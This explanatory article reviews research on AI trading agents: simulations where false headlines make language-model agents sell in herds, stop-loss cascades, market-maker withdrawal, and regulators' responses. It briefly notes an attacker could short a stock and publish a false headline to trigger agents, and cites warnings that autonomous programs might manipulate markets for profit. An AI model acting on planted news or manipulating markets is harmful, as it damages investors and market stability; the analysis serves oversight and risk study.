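The limit up-limit down (LULD) rule never paused trading in 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents' orders arrive over four minutes and the five-minute average that sets the price band falls along with the price. The real band moves in steps and lags a little more than the simulated one, so the real rule might work slightly better.

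Corroboration fails if the second source copies the first. If half of 400 agents accept this false confirmation, the market crashes in 88 percent of runs, about as often as with 200 unprotected agents. The replayed hoaxes also arrived through a news agency's account, a press-release service and accounts that looked verified, so checking the source's name would probably not have stopped them.

The outcome depends heavily on what an agent does at its loss limit. If it sells its shares, as an ordinary stop-loss order does, instead of just stopping trading, the first sales push other agents past their limits, and their sales push the next ones. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 such runs. The same loop occurred in the liquidation cascade of October 2025, but here a rule meant to protect each investor sets it off.

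The fast path also sometimes stops agents unnecessarily, because ordinary trading can move the price enough to trigger it. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

Nagaraj and Lee are much more pessimistic, concluding that monitoring and intervention cannot remove the risk created by a shared model and that only relying less on any single model can. Their proof assumes that the harmful act is irreversible and that no review can intercept it. In the simulation, the first sales do little damage, and a trading freeze takes effect before the rest. The simulation seems the better guide to price crashes, at least as long as the traders as a group need minutes to act.

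Few published designs include such brakes. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading agents and found that none could halt trading without first calling its language model. The code for seven is public, and none of the seven enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate risk agent, but its code contains neither. These agents are research prototypes that cannot send orders to an exchange, so a company that used one would have to build that connection and could include limits in it. American brokers must already block orders above preset credit or capital limits, but that rule might not stop an investor's agent from selling shares the investor owns.

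### How far to trust the simulation

The crash after the false headline still occurred under most changes to the market. With 400 agents, it happened in every run when the researchers doubled the number of value traders, halved the price impact or mixed the three models. In another check, Luna made each agent's decision live, given prices that other agents' sales had already moved, and the crash rate was the same as with the prepared probabilities. This supports using the prepared probabilities, but the check covered only 15 runs and only Luna, the one model that ignores prices.

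When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes instead of sharing one, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs. With 600 agents, the rate was back at 97 percent. Real agents don't share a clock, so 600 agents is the more realistic threshold.

The simulated market is simpler than any real one. It has no order book, and its value traders never run out of money or doubt that the share is worth $100. Such doubt contributed greatly to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The simulated recovery is therefore built in, and the falls may be too small. Other assumptions exaggerate the danger. Every agent owns the same share and can't sell gradually, and the market is only about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents for a false headline to cause a crash in every run.

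The simulation supports rough predictions. Someone who knew the model, the number of agents and the depth of the market could say whether a headline would probably cause a crash. An outsider can test the models cheaply but can't easily find out how many agents hold a particular stock. An attacker could bet on a fall in the price and then publish the headline, without tampering with any agent.

### Why market makers leave late and return later

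The value traders in Wang and Saxena's market always return. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) examines when traders who are paid to trade against a crowd withdraw, and what brings them back. Each agent in this study is defined by what it tries to maximise and learns what to do from the results of its actions; none is a language model.

The traders buy from and sell to a pool, a common arrangement for cryptocurrencies in which a formula sets the price without an order book. The pool holds two assets, and the product of their amounts must stay constant. Suppose it holds 1,000 coins and $100,000, so that a coin costs $100. If someone pays in $1,000, which is 1 percent of the pool's dollars, the pool must release 9.9 coins to keep the product constant, and the price rises by about 2 percent, to $102.01.

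Three groups trade in this pool. Herd-followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Riders seek profit and found that the way to make it is to trade ahead of the herd and close their positions one round later. Aldridge proves that betting against the herd always loses money for traders who pay a fee, unless something outside the model, such as a price on another exchange, pulls the price back. Market makers also take the other side of the herd's orders, but they are paid to do so.

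In Aldridge's numerical example, market makers earn 0.2 per unit and lose 0.3 times the probability that the price moves in the same direction as in the previous round, so they make money as long as this probability is below two thirds. Riders raise this probability, and market makers lower it by absorbing the herd's orders. The table, calculated from Aldridge's formulas, shows the probability for three amounts of rider capital. Capital is measured in units in which the herd trades 0.3 per round.

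| Rider capital | Market makers present | Market makers absent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 54.6% | 64.4% | They stay, and return if they had left |
| 0.35 | 63.2% | 68.8% | They stay if present and stay away if absent |
| 0.60 | 68.1% | 71.0% | They leave |

When rider capital rises above 0.51, all market makers leave at once. They return only when it falls below 0.21, because the price has become more persistent without them and each would lose money by coming back alone. Physicists and engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. The gap of 0.30 between the two limits equals the amount of herd trading that the market makers absorbed before they left.

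To restore liquidity, a regulator would therefore have to improve conditions well beyond the point at which liquidity collapsed. A general trading fee can drive riders out but never makes them trade against the herd. A rebate for market makers raises the limits at which they leave and return, so they leave later and return sooner.

The collapse in this example is sudden but modest. The average run of falling prices lengthens from 3.00 to 3.37 rounds. The market makers all leave together partly because the model treats them as identical. In a real market, some would probably leave earlier than others.

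### What volatility can't show

Aldridge's other main result, which concerns supervision, can be illustrated with a simpler version of the market in which each price change is news plus a push of fixed size. In one market, herd-followers push in the direction of the last change, and in another, arbitrageurs push against it. The two markets are identical when price changes are looked at one at a time. Half of the pushes go up and half go down in both, so the volatility, the frequency of large losses and the trading volume are the same.

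But runs of falls last much longer in the herding market. If the push is as large as a typical piece of news, a fall follows a fall 84 percent of the time under herding and 16 percent of the time under arbitrage. These runs last 6.3 rounds on average under herding and 1.2 under arbitrage. A regulator who monitors only volatility and volume cannot tell whether the traders are making crashes worse or dampening them.

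Counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row reveals the difference. Aldridge proves that this count needs at most 9(*s*/β)² × ln(1/δ) observations, where β is the size of the push, *s* the size of the news and δ the accepted risk of a wrong answer. For a 5 percent risk, 27 observations are enough if the push and the news are equally large. If the push is a tenth as large as the news, the guarantee requires about 2,700 observations, or nearly four months of hourly prices in a market that never closes. No method could work with fewer than about 80 in that case. A count of hourly prices would therefore be too slow to detect feedback that appears only during a crisis.

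Testing agents one at a time would not reveal the problem either. Aldridge's herd-follower sells half of a full position after every fall, so it never loses money for more than two rounds in a row. Its record looks safe, although its sales make the market's falls last longer.

Real data do not yet confirm the theory. In hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026, Aldridge found no clear tendency for price moves to continue or reverse. Bad hours clustered, but this was because volatile periods cluster, an effect the model leaves out.

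### What the authorities expect

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous programs might manipulate markets and cause crises to profit from them, according to The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025). A year later, official concern had shifted towards programs that behave alike, and the Bank was testing for herding that could amplify a sell-off, as deputy governor Sarah Breeden explained in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

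In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) named cyberattacks as her most immediate worry. On trading, she said that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could amplify volatility, and she raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

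In *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund similarly expects future flash crashes to come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), a speech at the same conference as Breeden's, he added that fast automated trading may spread to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well.

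In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, published 12 proposed practices for firms, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB warned in its consultation paper that shared models and data could cause correlated behaviour, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The practices are now final. Also in June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding by trading agents.

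All of these are warnings about what could happen, and none describes a crash that language-model agents caused.

Such agents might also steady prices. Adrian himself writes that AI can improve liquidity and help prices reflect news faster in normal conditions, and that well-governed systems could in time reduce human biases and make decisions more varied. Wang and Saxena's results partly support this. When the three models traded together, 400 agents deepened the larger crash to 12.8 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for DeepSeek alone, because a third of them did not sell on price. Two real hoaxes did no harm with Luna because it tends to require confirmation.

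Variety helped much less when the news was alarming. After the false SEC headline, the mixture of models crashed the market in 92 percent of runs with 200 agents, as often as DeepSeek alone. Giving the agents five different investor personalities lowered that rate to 4 percent, but with 400 agents the market crashed every time. Although the three models come from different companies, they all treated a report of an accounting investigation as a reason to sell. Many people would do the same, but they would probably not all sell everything within four minutes.

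### How much such agents really trade

Professional firms seem to make very little use of language-model agents for trading. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as current uses across finance.

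Private investors have gone further by opening accounts for AI agents to trade with. The American broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could let agents trade shares from a separate account, with access only to the money in it, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers in total. Wang and Saxena put the number at more than 150,000 by September, which would be about half a percent of the customer total. Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*.

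That article also mentions studies in which agents beat the market. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested agents' trading decisions in simulated or live markets, and only 47 of them reported explicit trading costs. Profits reported without these costs are a poor guide to whether people will keep using the agents.

Wang and Saxena point out that the 1,500 agents needed in their deeper market are about 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts. But the number of accounts measures how many people have tried the service, not how much money the agents trade. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same share, so together the 1,500 agents sell $45 million worth within a few minutes. If a typical account held $3,000 of that share, selling as much would take at least 15,000 accounts, a tenth of the total, all holding the share and ready to sell on the same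 headline. That is unlikely for most shares today, but less unlikely for those of a small company popular with private investors, which would also have a thinner market.
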